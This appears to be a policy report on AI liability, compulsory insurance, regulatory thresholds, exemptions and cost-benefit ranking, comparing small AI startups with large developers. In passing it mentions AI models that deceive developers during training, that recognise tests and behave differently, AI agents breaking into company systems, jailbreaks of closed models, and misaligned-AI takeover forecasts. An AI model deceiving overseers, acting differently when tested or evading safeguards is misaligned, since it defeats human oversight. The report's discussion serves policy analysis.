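*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) considers which AI companies a sudden $20 billion liability would bankrupt. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay, but startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't. OpenAI and Anthropic might survive if their investors put in more money. Anthropic is probably in a stronger position now because its revenue has multiplied since then.

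Trout, who works for an AI insurer, doubts that being unable to pay damages in full is the main reason labs take too little care. The formula counts only a firm's current assets, but founders also care about future profits and winning what they see as a historic race. A promising startup therefore has more reason to avoid a disaster than $50,000 a year suggests, though the race also gives it a reason to hurry.

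Even the largest firms could not pay full damages for the worst catastrophes. If the harm were $1 trillion, a firm with $100 billion would expect to pay for only a tenth of it.

### When the law requires insurance or proof of funds

A law could require every frontier developer to carry $10 billion of insurance. If insurers charged exactly the expected loss, the premium would be $10 million a year. The $50 million firm's expected cost would rise 200-fold, to a fifth of its assets, while the $100 billion firm's wouldn't change.

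This requirement would rightly keep out some firms, because their models would be worth less than the harm they might cause. But Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, points out that it would also keep out firms worth having, which can't afford the premium because their gains arrive only after they enter the market. Most AI startups are in this position. The best requirement may therefore be well below the full harm.

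Requiring proof of funds is less precise. A rule that demanded $10 billion in assets would exclude Discovery Loop, which could easily pay the $10 million expected cost. In Shavell's 2005 model, a minimum equal to the full harm is also too high, because a firm with slightly less, such as one with $9.9 billion, already has almost the right incentives, and excluding it achieves very little.

Compulsory insurance makes firms more careful only if insurers can tell how careful each firm is and adjust its premium. Otherwise, an insured firm has less to lose from an accident and may take less care. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a broker's finding that insurers can't properly evaluate frontier models, because developers restrict access and public tests are no longer hard enough for the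 best models. For now, requiring insurance could make it more expensive to enter the market without making models safer.

The usual precedent is nuclear power. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes strict but capped liability for catastrophes caused by AI developers, with compulsory insurance. Trout (2025) favours a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, that would cover a few major developers for catastrophic risks only. Developers couldn't rely on a "captive", a subsidiary that a company sets up to insure itself, which is an option that mostly suits rich companies. But a newcomer might have to buy its cover from an insurer owned by its rivals, so a regulator would need to stop the insurer from refusing or overcharging newcomers.

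### What insurers offered in 2025 and 2026

Ordinary business insurers have been preparing to stop covering AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard clauses that insurers can add to their policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) if generative AI caused them. The other two remove parts of that cover.

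According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers applied to use AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. Approval doesn't mean an insurer will use the exclusion, and AIG said it had no current plans to. But *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most clients of brokers hadn't checked their policies.

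For lawsuits of ordinary size, a small developer may find it easier than OpenAI to buy all the insurance it needs. Specialist insurers offer AI cover of up to about $25 million or $50 million per customer, which could protect everything a small startup owns. OpenAI's cover is larger but much less adequate. Dey (2025), relaying a Financial Times report for Reuters, put it at up to $300 million, although one source said it was far lower. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) noted that OpenAI had raised $60 billion from investors, 200 times as much.

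But $300 million is only 3% of a $10 billion mandate. Trout adds that existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Shavell found that most of the compulsory insurance laws he examined let a firm use its own assets to make up any shortfall in cover. If an AI law did the same, Google could use its own assets to comply, but a startup couldn't comply however much it was willing to pay for insurance.

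### Lawyers, investors and customers

Even without a mandate, being sued is harder on a small firm. In the United States each side usually pays its own lawyers, so a firm with $50 million in assets that spends $5 million defending a case loses a tenth of its assets even if it wins. On the other hand, lawyers who work for a share of the damages prefer to sue companies with money. Anthropic's 2025 copyright settlement cost $1.5 billion, more than Discovery Loop has raised. Econofact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) warns that such claims could bankrupt many uninsured companies, and notes that AI companies face them before they make a profit.

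Investors can't lose more than they put in, so a $10 billion claim is no worse than a $2 billion one for the backers of a $1.2 billion lab, because either would wipe out their stake. If they put the chance of losing it at 5%, they will value the lab about 5% lower, and if they can't estimate the chance, they may not invest at all. According to the National Law Review, the AI LEAD Act would cover harm that happened before it became law, so investors would also have to consider every model the lab had already released.

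Business customers often want proof of insurance before they buy. Trout calls general liability and cyber policies practically a prerequisite for selling to large companies. If those policies exclude AI, a startup could lose a sale even if no one has sued it.

Customers may also want an indemnity, a promise to cover their losses if someone sues them for using the model. CSIS reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google indemnify customers against intellectual property claims. A startup with $50 million can make the same promise, but it could pay at most half of a $100 million claim. The large developers' advantage in indemnities is mostly confined to intellectual property, because they promise little for most other kinds of harm. For example, OpenAI's standard terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

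The AI LEAD Act could extend that advantage to other kinds of harm. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* explains that courts couldn't enforce contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability. The National Law Review adds that a deployer, a business that uses the model, could ask a court to drop it from a lawsuit if the developer was available and solvent. A hospital could make that request if it had bought its model from Google, but would have to stay in the lawsuit if it had bought from a startup that later went bankrupt. A cautious hospital would therefore choose Google.

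A startup's larger partners can also become defendants. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide to proceed against both Character Technologies, a chatbot startup, and Google, which had close ties to it. Shavell's 1986 paper recommends extending liability to partners that can control the risk. This gives victims a defendant who can pay, but it may also make large companies less willing to supply or fund startups.

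### Open-weight developers

A company that sells access to a closed model earns more as people use it more, which helps pay for the added risk of lawsuits, but an open-weight developer may earn nothing from an extra download. If each of the roughly 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models had a one-in-a-million chance a year of causing $10 million of harm, and courts always held Alibaba liable, it would pay an average of $1.5 million a year.

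The original developer's share of this risk depends on who the law holds responsible for a modified model. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have kept the original developer responsible for modified copies unless someone had retrained the model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Few small modifiers would use that much computing power.

The AI LEAD Act would treat a deployer as a developer if it made a "substantial modification", which PolicyRisk summarises as a deliberate, unauthorised change to the product's purpose, function or design. But most open-weight licences allow people to change the model, so a court might decide that a change was authorised and hold the original developer responsible. CongressDocket's *A bill to establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products* adds that uses the developer intended don't count as modification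 or misuse, and that courts could infer intent from how the developer distributed the product. Publishing a model for anyone to adapt could suggest a very wide range of intended uses. A developer might protect itself, at very little cost, by forbidding dangerous changes in its licence, such as removing safeguards.

Amazon has far more to lose from such lawsuits than a small lab and could decide that Ergo isn't worth the risk. Chinese developers might have less to fear, because an American court would struggle to collect damages from a company with no assets in the United States, even though LegisTrack's *AI LEAD Act* describes separate rules for foreign providers. Liability could therefore leave open-weight models mostly to developers who can't pay damages or whom victims can't easily sue.

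### Universities

Some universities have legal protection that startups lack. Texas limits most injury claims against the state, including its public universities, to $500,000 per incident and allows only certain kinds of claim. On the earlier figures, the University of Texas's expected liability for a 1-in-1,000 risk of a $10 billion disaster would be at most $500 a year, a hundredth of the $50 million firm's. Most states no longer give charities general immunity, but Massachusetts caps damages at $20,000 when a charity causes harm through its charitable work. That cap could cover much of MIT's research.

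The AI LEAD Act might treat a public university as a developer, because the bill text from the Senate Judiciary Committee includes government entities in its definition of a "person". States' constitutional immunity would probably still block most private claims for damages against it.

These protections may not cover companies that professors start or businesses that fund their research. A university may also be more cautious than its legal risk requires. Its lawyers have little reason to approve a risky release, because the university earns little from releasing a model and has a reputation, and often an endowment, to protect.

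Academics who test other developers' models face another legal risk, because companies' terms of use may forbid the tests. In 2024 more than 100 researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies to promise not to sue people or close their accounts for doing good-faith safety research. Such a promise would put little burden on the companies and would matter most to academics who can't afford lawyers.

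### Fault and safe harbours

The United States has no general federal law on AI liability. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected topics, listed only one enacted law as of August 2026, on non-consensual intimate images. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) reports that California legislators dropped liability provisions from SB 53 and that industry lobbying weakened the bill. Most cases therefore depend on ordinary state law.

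A negligence standard helps small developers because they can avoid liability by being careful. But courts often judge care by what others in the industry do. If a court took the leading labs' safety work as its standard, a startup might need the same $3.5 million of tests to defend itself. Under strict liability, the startup wouldn't have to argue about its methods, but it would lose more cases. The AI LEAD Act contains both standards, and would allow claims over careless design or poor warnings as well as over products that are defective and unreasonably dangerous.

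Europe has moved towards strict liability for software. The EU withdrew its planned AI Liability Directive in 2025, but its revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which should protect a university that gives a model away but may not protect a business such as Mistral.

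A safe harbour protects developers from some lawsuits if they meet specified conditions. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers whose models are used by professionals such as doctors, provided they publish certain technical information and keep it up to date. California's SB 813, also from 2025, would have given developers a defence in some injury cases if a private oversight body had certified them.

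Safe harbours tend to be worth more to large firms because those firms have more to lose. Suppose a developer could escape all liability by paying for a $525,000 audit, the price estimated earlier. The $100 billion firm would save $10 million in expected payments and come out about $9.5 million ahead. The $50 million firm would save only $50,000 and end up $475,000 worse off. The audit would be worth buying for the small firm if it also faced a one-in-ten chance each year of a $5 million legal bill that the safe harbour would prevent.

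A safe harbour can also make AI models less safe if its conditions are easy to meet. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses a mathematical model of an AI company that provides only as much evidence about its product as customers require, and does too little to prevent harm. Liability for actual harm gives the company a reason to do more, even if outsiders can't check its work. A safe harbour that protected the company for completing paperwork would remove that reason. However, the mathematical model assumes the company can pay any damages, so the result applies better to Google than to a startup that couldn't pay them.

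Criminal penalties can influence people who have little money to lose. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models after AI agents broke into companies' systems. A prison sentence would threaten the founder of a $50 million lab as much as an executive at Google. That threat could make the founder more careful or deter them from starting the lab. In October a House Democrat proposed a draft bill to make it easier for victims to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Easier lawsuits would increase the pressure on Google much more than on a startup that couldn't pay the damages.

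## Can exemptions and shared costs remove the disadvantage?

Exemptions and subsidies can remove most of the financial cost of a safety rule for a small developer. They do much less to reduce delay, which can hurt a well-funded startup more than the expense of paperwork or tests. An exemption also removes whatever protection the rule gave the public, while a subsidy keeps the rule in force and has taxpayers pay for compliance.

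| Design | Who gains most | What it costs | How a developer could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue threshold | Startups with few sales | Nobody checks dangerous models from labs without sales | Book sales through another company |
| Computation threshold | Universities and small labs | Misses capable models that needed little training | Train just below the limit, or leave some computing out of the count |
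| Duties tied to the company | Labs with modest research budgets | Misses followers that spend little | Split research spending between companies |
| Research exemption | Academic labs | Nobody checks research models that leak | Fund a university project, then sell the result |
| Later start dates | Startups | Months without protection | Rush out a release before the date |
| Fee waivers | Startups and non-profits | Lost fee income | Apply through a small subsidiary |
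| Publicly funded testing | Startups and small open-weight developers | Perhaps $3.5 million a model | Send in unfinished models for free debugging |
| Shared computing | Academic labs | Hundreds of millions of dollars a year | Present commercial work as research |

### Revenue, computation or the company

Revenue is easy to check, but it can lag far behind what a lab's models can do. California and New York use revenue from the previous calendar year, so a lab with sales of $400 million in 2026 and $4 billion in 2027 would count as small for all of 2027. Anthropic grew about that fast in 2025. An open-weight developer that gives its models away might never reach the revenue threshold.

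A computation threshold applies before a model earns anything, and it spares nearly every university. But the amount of computing used in training has become a poor guide to ability. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese firm Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 operations. xAI's Grok 4, released six months earlier, took about 86 times as many and scored slightly lower on Epoch AI's general index of capability. Grok 4 was above the American threshold of 10^26, while Kimi K2.5 was below even the EU's 10^25. OpenAI's GPT-5 also came in under the American line, at about 6.6 × 10^25. (The Grok and GPT-5 figures are speculative.)

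*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) explains one problem with limits based on the amount of computation used in training. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, does better when it has more time to think about a question, and that thinking doesn't count as training. There are also disputes about whether to count the computation used when a developer has one model write training data for the next, restarts a failed run, or lets a model keep learning after release. Developers have an incentive to choose whichever method of counting keeps them under the limit, and an agency would have to audit their training records to check. As computing gets cheaper, a limit set at a fixed number of operations also gradually covers smaller firms.

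Ball and Ramakrishnan would tie the duties to the company instead. Their sample text would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is illustrative. Counting planned spending would prevent a fast-growing lab from going unregulated for a year.

A covered company's duties would apply to everything it does, including how it guards its training secrets, screens staff who might sabotage its systems and uses unreleased models. It could report at regular intervals and before major decisions, so no one would have to decide what counts as a "new" model. That would help a developer that updates its model every month.

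Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten frontier developers in the United States. The rule would not cover Discovery Loop unless it planned to spend most of its $1.2 billion in one year. It also would not cover an American firm with a budget like Z.ai's, even if that firm's models were as capable.

A company could try to avoid the rules by dividing its research budget among several subsidiaries. American law can already treat companies under common control as one, for example in banking and labour law. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect evasion to be obvious in such a small industry. Evasion would be less obvious if an incumbent paid for research at a lab it didn't control.

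### The cost of crossing the line

A threshold can make growth unprofitable for a firm just below it. The range of sales in which the firm would be better off staying small is:

range = yearly cost of crossing ÷ profit on each extra dollar of sales

On the earlier estimates, a developer that passes $500 million in revenue would pay about $2 million a year for the full disclosure duties and $3.5 million for tests. If it makes 40 cents on each extra dollar of sales, it would need about $14 million in sales above the threshold ($5.5 million ÷ 0.4) to cover these costs. A firm with sales of $499 million would lower its profit by growing to $505 million but not by growing to $520 million. A startup that doubles its sales every year would go from $500 million to $514 million in about two weeks, so it has little reason to stay below the threshold.

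A more demanding rule could change that. If crossing the threshold also meant needing a licence whose delays cost $30 million a year, the range would widen to about $89 million, or nearly three months of growth at the same pace. The incumbents crossed the threshold long ago, so only a challenger would face this choice. It might sell itself to an incumbent that already has a compliance department. According to ACT, more than 90% of startup exits are acquisitions, so a threshold could encourage takeovers of the firms most likely to threaten the leaders.

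Legislators can reduce the jump in compliance costs by adding duties in steps as a firm's sales grow. If the $5.5 million built up evenly between $500 million and $1 billion of sales, each extra dollar of sales would add about one cent of compliance costs against 40 cents of profit, so no firm would gain by limiting its sales.

The best evidence on thresholds comes from France, where many labour laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees. The firm must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. An unusually large number of French firms have just under 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) estimated in *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution* that these laws act like a 2.3% tax on labour and cost 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Small firms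 gained the most and workers lost the most. An exemption can therefore help the firms it covers while making the country poorer.

The effect on innovation is more relevant to AI. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, found that the share of French firms that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees. Firms usually patent more when their export markets grow, but firms just below that threshold responded much less. Aghion and colleagues estimate that the laws act like a 2.6% tax on profit and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%. Most of the loss comes from firms that innovate less once they reach a certain size, and only a small part comes from fewer new firms entering the market.

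The laws discouraged only incremental patents. A firm that expects to cross the threshold prefers to exceed it by a wide margin, so it still pursues big ideas. On that evidence, a revenue threshold would do little to deter a lab that hopes to overtake OpenAI, but it could deter one with $490 million in sales that is improving steadily.

Aghion and colleagues also found that French firms shifted towards labour-saving inventions. A computation threshold might similarly push labs towards methods that need less training. This would make entering the market cheaper, but the threshold would miss more capable models.

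The French percentages themselves don't apply to AI because they come from an entire economy with many firms near the threshold, whereas a frontier AI threshold might have one or two firms near it.

### How long an exemption stays safe

The central objection to all these exemptions is that a model's danger depends on what it can do, not on its maker's revenue. A model that helps someone engineer an epidemic is just as dangerous from a 43-person lab as from Google. Circular A-4 gives the objection some official support by discouraging agencies from burdening large firms more heavily just because they can afford it. An exemption is easiest to defend while the exempt developers' models are well behind the frontier.

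There is no good measure of how far small American startups trail the leading firms. The lag of open-weight models is the nearest substitute, because many of these models come from firms with much smaller budgets than the leaders. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the score of each major open-weight release on a general index and counts the days since a public closed model first matched it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, compares models on hacking tasks, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) describes Epoch AI's index of cyber skills.

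| Open-weight model | What the tests measured | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, at release | General ability | 2 | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo, at release | General ability | 6 | Raschka |
| Best models since January 2026, on average | General ability | 4 | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Long attacks on a simulated network | just under 7 | AISI |
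| GLM-5.3 | Cyber skills | 6–7 | Barry |

The gap has no clear trend. The average gap in general ability grew from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. AISI found that the gap in hacking ability had shrunk from 6–10 months for models released during most of 2025 to 4–7 months.

If a leading lab releases a model with a dangerous new ability, developers with much less money may match it within two to seven months. That is too little time for an agency to notice the danger and then rewrite an exemption. The Commerce Department's 2024 reporting rule was still unfinished four months after the department proposed it. The exemption would need to end automatically, for example for any model that matches one that has already failed a safety test. Officials could get more warning by examining the leading labs' unreleased models, because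 Raschka notes that the labs may reach these scores in private first.

An AI ability can become much cheaper to use within a year. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best models from a year or less before. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracked the price of using models that reached a given score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The price fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores, but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Lower prices for using models don't mean that any startup can afford to train one.

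A model that is half a year behind can still do harm. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could take Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

However, models like GLM-5.3 also weaken the case for regulating small American developers. If a free Chinese model can do everything a startup's model can, someone who wants to misuse the startup's model can download the Chinese one instead. An exemption adds serious risk mainly when a startup's model is more capable than the best open-weight model. Most small developers will never build such a model, but a lab with $1.2 billion may well be trying to.

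### Does most of the risk come from the leaders?

Ball and Ramakrishnan take the objection about small developers seriously, but reply that even if dangerous abilities spread widely, the most powerful models will still carry risks of their own, such as a system that deceives its developer during training. The government needs to learn about those risks early, and only a few companies can provide that information. They admit that they have no very good answer to the dangers from less advanced models, although they favour heavy spending to protect critical infrastructure.

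The evidence so far supports them on where new abilities appear. According to Epoch AI, American companies have developed every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. One company can also jump well ahead of the rest. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on cyber tests. AISI said that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, and warned that the 4–7 month gap doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will make the same jump.

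But risk also depends on safeguards, and followers' safeguards can be weaker. The safety non-profit SaferAI tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on harmful tasks in hacking and biology, as reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The model was a few months behind the leaders in ability and refused none of the tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. Testers have also found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though developers of closed models can at least repair their safeguards.

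All this supports regulating the leaders first, but not exempting everyone else from everything. One compromise is to require only a short screening test from small developers, which could be cheap. AISI paid about $85 for each attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 at a simulated attack that would take a human expert around 20 hours, and about $46 for each attempt by GLM-5.2. Ten attempts at the higher price would cost about $850. Experts have to build the test first, but the government could pay for that once and let every developer use it.

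### Paying with public money

Full testing for small developers would be much more expensive. At $3.5 million a model, testing one model a year from each of ten developers would cost $35 million a year, more than twice the current budget of CAISI, the US government's testing body. Testing takes the same staff and chips whoever pays for it, so a subsidy doesn't reduce the rule's cost to society. But it allows firms that couldn't afford testing to enter the market, without lowering the safety standard.

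A subsidy also doesn't shorten the queue for the few qualified testers, and could lengthen it, because developers have less reason to limit how many tests they request when the tests are free. The government could limit the queue by paying for one round of tests per model and spending some of the money on training testers.

Fee waivers help even less. If a licence application cost $200,000, waiving the fee would save a startup less than 1% of the $30 million it might spend during a 90-day wait. A guaranteed decision date would be worth far more to the startup.

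Later start dates let small developers learn from the leaders' experience, as later applicants did with medical devices. But an extra year is longer than any gap in the table above, so exempt developers could catch up with the models that prompted the rule. It would be safer to delay only the paperwork and require tests for dangerous abilities from the start.

A research exemption works best if it depends on what happens to the model rather than who built it. A university that trains a deceptive model on secure computers for safety research puts few people at risk, but publishing the weights would be far riskier. An exemption that ended on release would cover the research but not the published model. It would also stop a company from paying a university to build a model and then selling it without the usual checks.

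Shared computing addresses a different disadvantage, the cost of chips. ACT wants Congress to fund the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing, data and models, and cites an official estimate that this would take $2.25 billion over six years. That is $375 million a year, about as much as Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure every three and a half days in the third quarter of 2026. The funding would greatly help academics but wouldn't create a rival to Anthropic.

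ACT also points out that large companies already give startups free or cheap access to AI tools. This helps startups that build on other firms' models, but a lab that wants to compete with those large companies would be relying on its rivals for tools.

### Waiting until AI can do the compliance work

In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a working paper for the Institute for Law & AI, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) propose a way to lower the cost of compliance for everyone. Congress would pass a safety law now, but it would take effect only when AI could do most of the work of complying with it, a condition they call an "automatability trigger". O'Keefe and Frazier place themselves on opposite sides of the debate about how strictly to regulate AI, and the paper is their attempt to reduce the conflict.

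Their example is a law against exporting the weights of certain models without permission. It would cover a model that cost more than $10 million in computing to train and that made an untrained person 50% more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen, or halved the cost of doing so. At present it takes human experts to judge this. The law would therefore begin one month after the Commerce Secretary found an automated test that:

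- wrongly flags no more than 1% of harmless models and misses no more than 1% of dangerous ones
- costs no more than $10,000 per model and is available to every covered firm on fair terms
- produces a summary that people can easily check

The numbers are placeholders. The price limit is the main attraction for small developers. It would cap the cost for every firm, whereas a revenue threshold makes only rich firms pay.

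AI can already do some compliance work, such as drafting a model report, tracking changes in the law and running standard tests. AISI's simulated attacks cost far less than $10,000 per model. But automation can also be expensive, and the computing for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in cost $400,000.

The limit on errors is a harder problem than the price. To be 95% confident that a test misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, an agency would have to run it on about 300 models known to be dangerous and find that it catches every one. No such collection exists, and building one would be hazardous. Confirming that all 300 models are dangerous would cost $120 million, assuming one human study per model at the earlier figure of $400,000 each. If Congress adopted the sample numbers unchanged, the law might not take effect for years.

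That delay is the main risk of this approach. O'Keefe and Frazier accept that dangerous abilities could arrive before the compliance tools, and the law would then take effect too late. A legislature could guard against this by setting a final date on which the law takes effect even if the tools are not ready. O'Keefe and Frazier also warn that someone could use an automated test for dangerous biology as a training signal to build a more dangerous model.

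Some tasks would still need people, such as guarding a data centre or running safety tests that depend on humans trying to provoke a model into misbehaving. If AI took over 80% of the work of the five-person test team in the earlier budget and half of the outside audit, the cost would fall from $3.5 million to about $1.9 million, not counting the cost of the AI. AI can't shorten a waiting period that the law sets in days, so the trigger suits disclosure and routine testing better than licensing.

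It could also make startups dependent on their rivals. If the only approved tools ran on models from OpenAI or Anthropic, a startup would have to pay those companies, and perhaps show them its unreleased model, to comply. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that regulators might give approved tools special legal status only when several vendors offer them. A small lab would benefit if at least one of those tools used an open-weight model that the lab could run on its own computers.

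## Could competition effects change which option ranks best?

Lost competition can change the ranking when two options are close on everything else. In the illustrative example below, it moves licensing from first to second. If a catastrophe were ten times as likely, licensing would stay well ahead despite the same loss. But competition may also affect how likely a catastrophe is, and that effect could decide the ranking no matter how large the danger is.

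### Two break-even questions

The agency uses break-even analysis to calculate how large an unmeasured benefit or cost would have to be to change a conclusion, then judges whether the true figure is likely to be that large.

The 2003 version of Circular A-4 has agencies consider when a rule's net benefits would reach zero. In the 2023 version, OMB also had them consider when a different option would become best. It suggested using this method for catastrophes when an agency can estimate the damage but not the odds. The agency can then calculate how far a rule would have to reduce the odds to beat the alternatives.

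Agencies can still ask the second question under the 2003 text because the 1993 executive order behind both versions directs them to choose the approach with the highest net benefits unless a statute requires another.

### Four options compared

Suppose that without a new rule there is a 0.1% chance each year that frontier AI causes a catastrophe costing $10,000 billion. The expected loss is:

0.1% × $10,000 billion = $10 billion a year

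Each option removes part of this risk and has a direct cost, mostly for compliance. The competition loss includes deadweight loss and any loss of innovation or variety, but not transfers from buyers to sellers. All figures are illustrative, and dollar amounts are in billions per year.

| Option | Risk reduction | Safety benefit | Direct cost | Net benefit before competition loss | Competition loss | Net benefit after competition loss |
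|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 5% | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Liability | 10% | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Testing | 20% | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Licensing | 35% | 3.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Licensing leads testing by $0.8 billion before the competition losses and trails it by $0.2 billion afterwards.

An agency that asked only when net benefits reach zero could miss a change in ranking. Licensing falls behind testing once lost competition costs more than $1.0 billion a year, but its net benefits don't reach zero until that cost reaches $2.5 billion. At a cost of $1.2 billion, licensing would still have positive net benefits, but testing would have larger ones.

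### When the order flips

The net benefit of each option is:

net benefit = risk reduction × expected loss − direct cost − competition loss

Testing beats licensing when its net benefit is higher. Rearranging the terms gives the condition for the order to flip:

extra competition loss > extra risk reduction × expected loss − extra direct cost

"Extra" means licensing's figure minus testing's. In the example, the right-hand side is:

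(35% − 20%) × $10 billion − ($1.0 billion − $0.3 billion) = $0.8 billion

Licensing's extra competition loss is $1.0 billion, which reverses the ranking. If the catastrophe were ten times as likely, the expected loss would be $100 billion and the break-even point would rise to $14.3 billion.

| Expected catastrophic loss per year | Extra competition loss that puts testing ahead |
|---|---|
| $2 billion | None, because testing already leads |
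| $5 billion | $0.05 billion |
| $10 billion | $0.8 billion |
| $20 billion | $2.3 billion |
| $100 billion | $14.3 billion |

If licensing causes an extra competition loss of $1.0 billion, that loss changes whether licensing or testing ranks higher only when the expected catastrophic loss is between about $4.7 billion and $11.3 billion a year. Below that range, licensing's direct cost alone puts it behind testing, and above it, licensing's extra safety is worth more than the lost competition. For a $10 trillion catastrophe, the range corresponds to a yearly probability of 0.047% to 0.113%.

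Within that range, a small price rise can be enough to change which option ranks best. In the earlier example of a $100 billion market with a 40% starting margin, a 1.6% price rise causes a deadweight loss of $1.0 billion, at which point licensing no longer ranks best. An agency that assumed prices started at marginal cost would put the required rise at 11.5%. If the risk were ten times as large, prices would have to rise by about 19%, even with the 40% margin.

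### Which inputs can anyone estimate?

Direct costs are the easiest to estimate, because an agency can ask developers what they spend. At the earlier estimate of $3.5 million a model, the $0.3 billion for testing would cover tests of about 86 models a year. A dozen developers would probably need far fewer tests, so much of the $0.3 billion would have to be the cost of delay.

Price effects are harder to estimate because an agency can see today's prices and margins, but not the prices that a missing competitor would have brought. It also may not know whether stronger price competition would help buyers. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models two firms that adapt another company's AI model and sell the result. In the model, policies that promote price competition between the two firms help consumers only when the costs of computing or preparing data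 are high. When those costs are low, lower prices mainly give the firms less reason to improve their products. This result concerns businesses that build on frontier models, so it is weaker evidence about competition between frontier developers.

Lost innovation is even harder to measure. In the 2023 circular, OMB used permit requirements as an example of a rule that can stop firms from adopting new products and methods. It said the resulting cost may be large but is difficult to measure, and told agencies to describe who would bear it and how.

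The probability of a catastrophe is the weakest input. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) cites a forecasting group that gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. Spread evenly over 75 years, 5% is about 0.07% a year and 25% is about 0.38%. With the example's other numbers, the ranking would flip with an extra competition loss of $0.3 billion at the lower probability and about $5 billion at the higher one. The disasters these forecasters have in mind would also cost far more than $10,000 billion, which would raise both of those losses.

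There is also little evidence about how much each rule reduces the risk. Licensing's 15-point advantage over testing depends on how often developers would release a model after it failed a test. Both options also rely on test results, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently. If that halved the risk reduction from both options, the break-even point would fall from $0.8 billion to $0.05 billion.

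In the example, licensing would tie with testing if it reduced risk by 37% instead of 35%. Nobody can estimate a rule's effect on catastrophic risk that precisely, so an agency with these results should treat the two options as tied and explain which assumptions favour each.

### Can more rivals make a catastrophe more likely?

The example assumes that competition affects prices and products but not the risk of catastrophe. In several economic models of AI races, competition can also affect that risk, and in most of these models developers are less cautious when they have more rivals.

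*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. Choosing a lower safety level therefore makes a team more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster.

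Three numbers determine the result:

- n is the number of teams
- e is "enmity", which runs from 0 if a team doesn't care who succeeds to 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster
- μ is the top of the range of capability, so a high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners

Suppose no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team. The cost is a higher chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

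s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n

This gives s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1, and therefore:

chance of disaster = 1 − μ ÷ (e × n)

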